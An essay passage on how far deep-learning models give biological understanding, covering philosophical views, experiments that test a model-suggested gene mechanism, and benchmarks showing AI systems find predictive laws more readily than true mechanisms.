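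Räz and Beisbart also think that understanding comes in degrees. Someone can grasp how the items in a subject are connected, even if the connections are only correlations. Philosophers call this objectual understanding, and a deep network can provide some of it. Explanatory understanding requires something close to the actual mechanism. They doubt that Deep Patient gives even a how-possibly explanation of disease, because its success shows only that prediction from medical records is possible. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) compares machine-learning models to phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving the mechanism behind it. The B model fits that description well.

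Florian Boge, another philosopher Oh and Jin cite, distinguishes opacity about how a network changes during training from opacity about what it has learned. He warns that a network can make a discovery that nobody can explain. Named concepts and pathway nodes may reduce the second kind of opacity if their labels are accurate. But we know exactly what the A and B models have learned, and we still don't know which gene makes the cell divide.

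Another philosopher, Durán (2025), thinks in *Beyond transparency* that people who demand transparency look for justification in the wrong place. On his view, computational reliabilism, a person can be justified in believing an algorithm's output because the algorithm is reliable, without knowing how it works. He looks for signs of reliability in formal methods, performance measures, the competence of experts and the research culture around the algorithm.

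By that standard, the biologist can reasonably believe either model's prediction about an ordinary cell. Oh and Jin agree with him about predictions but not about mechanisms, which is a sensible division. A good record on similar proteins may be enough for choosing which of 500 proteins to test for DNA binding, but not for learning how one of them binds. A record also covers only the conditions in which the model was tested, and the B model's predictions were all correct only until the first knockout.

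### Turning a model's account into a finding

Oh and Jin argue that an explanation faithful to the model isn't necessarily even a how-possibly explanation of nature, because the feature it identifies may be an accident of the training data. It becomes a serious hypothesis when it fits independent theory, agrees with evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or can be tested on the phenomenon itself. A how-actually explanation also requires evidence that rules out rival explanations.

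Many projects stop at suggesting hypotheses, as an older cancer study did. Hanczar, Zehraoui and colleagues (2020), in *Biological interpretation of deep neural network for phenotype prediction*, trained a network on gene activity in 22,310 tissue samples. It correctly classified 95.7% of another 5,577 samples as cancerous or not. The genes that most influenced its predictions included more known cancer genes than expected by chance, although the statistical evidence was modest. The researchers reasonably proposed that their method could suggest hypotheses for biologists to investigate. But a gene may be more active in tumours because tumour cells divide quickly, and blocking that gene might not slow the cancer at all.

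In the two-gene example, a good experiment would have three parts:

1. Disable A and B in separate groups of cells and see which group stops dividing.
2. Measure the other gene in each group. If B normally switched on A, disabling B would also silence A and stop division, and B would look like the direct cause.
3. Put a working copy of A back into the cells that lack it. If division resumes, the loss of A stopped it, and not accidental damage from the gene editing.

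The splicing researchers used similar logic when they broke and then restored an RNA stem loop, and so did the BPNet team when it broke two motifs separately. The *MDM4* experiments tested only the gene, not P-NET's pathways.

One result is rarely conclusive. Suppose disabling A stops division 90% of the time if A is the cause, and 10% of the time if it isn't, because editing sometimes harms cells. Starting from even odds, one positive result raises the probability that A is the cause to

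0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9

and a second, independent one raises it to

0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99

The second test should cut the gene at a different place, since repeating the same cut could repeat the same accidental damage.

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can often check a proposed solution immediately and at almost no cost. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each settles only part of the question. Biologists can therefore test only a few hypotheses, and a faithful explanation is most useful for choosing which ones.

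Outside evidence can come from many observations rather than a single decisive experiment. Fine, Creeggan and colleagues (2026), in *The power of theory in the life sciences*, point out that Darwin arrived at natural selection mainly by combining known facts. A proposed mechanism gains support when it also accounts for observations that played no part in suggesting it. They warn that a "virtual cell", a model that simulates a cell's behaviour, may predict a response correctly from statistical regularities that don't reflect the true mechanism. They also think a model's unexpected failures may be especially informative. The B model's failure on cells without B is an example, because it shows that the earlier successes depended on the two genes rising together.

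### Having AI write the mechanism down

Researchers can use an AI system to propose a scientific model instead of explaining a predictor. The model might be a set of equations whose parts stand for genes, molecules and reactions. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) defines a mechanism as something that couples entities with the transformation acting on them, such as a biochemical pathway. In Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl discuss how AI is starting to change the way scientists build and interpret such models.

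For the dividing cells, an AI system might propose

rate of division = k × A

where k is the strength of A's effect. The biologist needs no separate explanation, because solving the equation is what produces the prediction.

But the system could also propose k × B, which fits the ordinary cells equally well. This problem is general, because real datasets "rarely identify a unique and fully specified mechanism" (*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, 2026). That paper's benchmark therefore uses data from mechanisms that the researchers control, and tests an AI system's hypothesis by what it implies under new conditions.

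Explicit equations do make it easier to choose the next experiment. With k set to 1, both equations predict a rate of 1 for an ordinary active cell, so measuring another one wouldn't show which is right. For a cell with A disabled, one equation predicts 0 and the other predicts 1, so making and measuring that cell would distinguish them. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) applies this idea more generally. It combines a language model with Bayesian experiment design, which selects experiments by how much their results are likely to reveal, and aims to find mechanistic models from less data.

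Current AI systems are better at finding equations that predict than at finding the right mechanism. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) tests this in invented universes whose laws the researchers know. It scores prediction and mechanism separately, and credits the mechanism only if the proposed law closely matches the true one in both form and results. A law that predicts well but fails this test is a "predictive alternative", as the equation k × B would be.

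MechBench, a benchmark from Tsinghua University, makes a similar distinction, which its developers compare to the difference between Kepler, who described how the planets move, and Newton, who explained why. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6-sol, recovered 35% of the laws in the main set but only 13.75% of the mechanisms, according to 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. *EurekaBench* (2026), which covers several sciences, found that the strongest of seven agents came close to human scientists in predictive accuracy but scored much lower on scientific insight. The agents tended to focus on improving their predictions.

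Researchers can score a proposed mechanism on a benchmark with invented laws because they wrote the answer in advance. Nobody has such an answer for a real cell, so an equation from an AI system remains a how-possibly explanation until someone tests it. The right equation may also not be among the candidates. If disabling gene A and disabling gene B each left cell division unchanged, neither equation could be right, and the biologist might next consider a third gene that switches both on.
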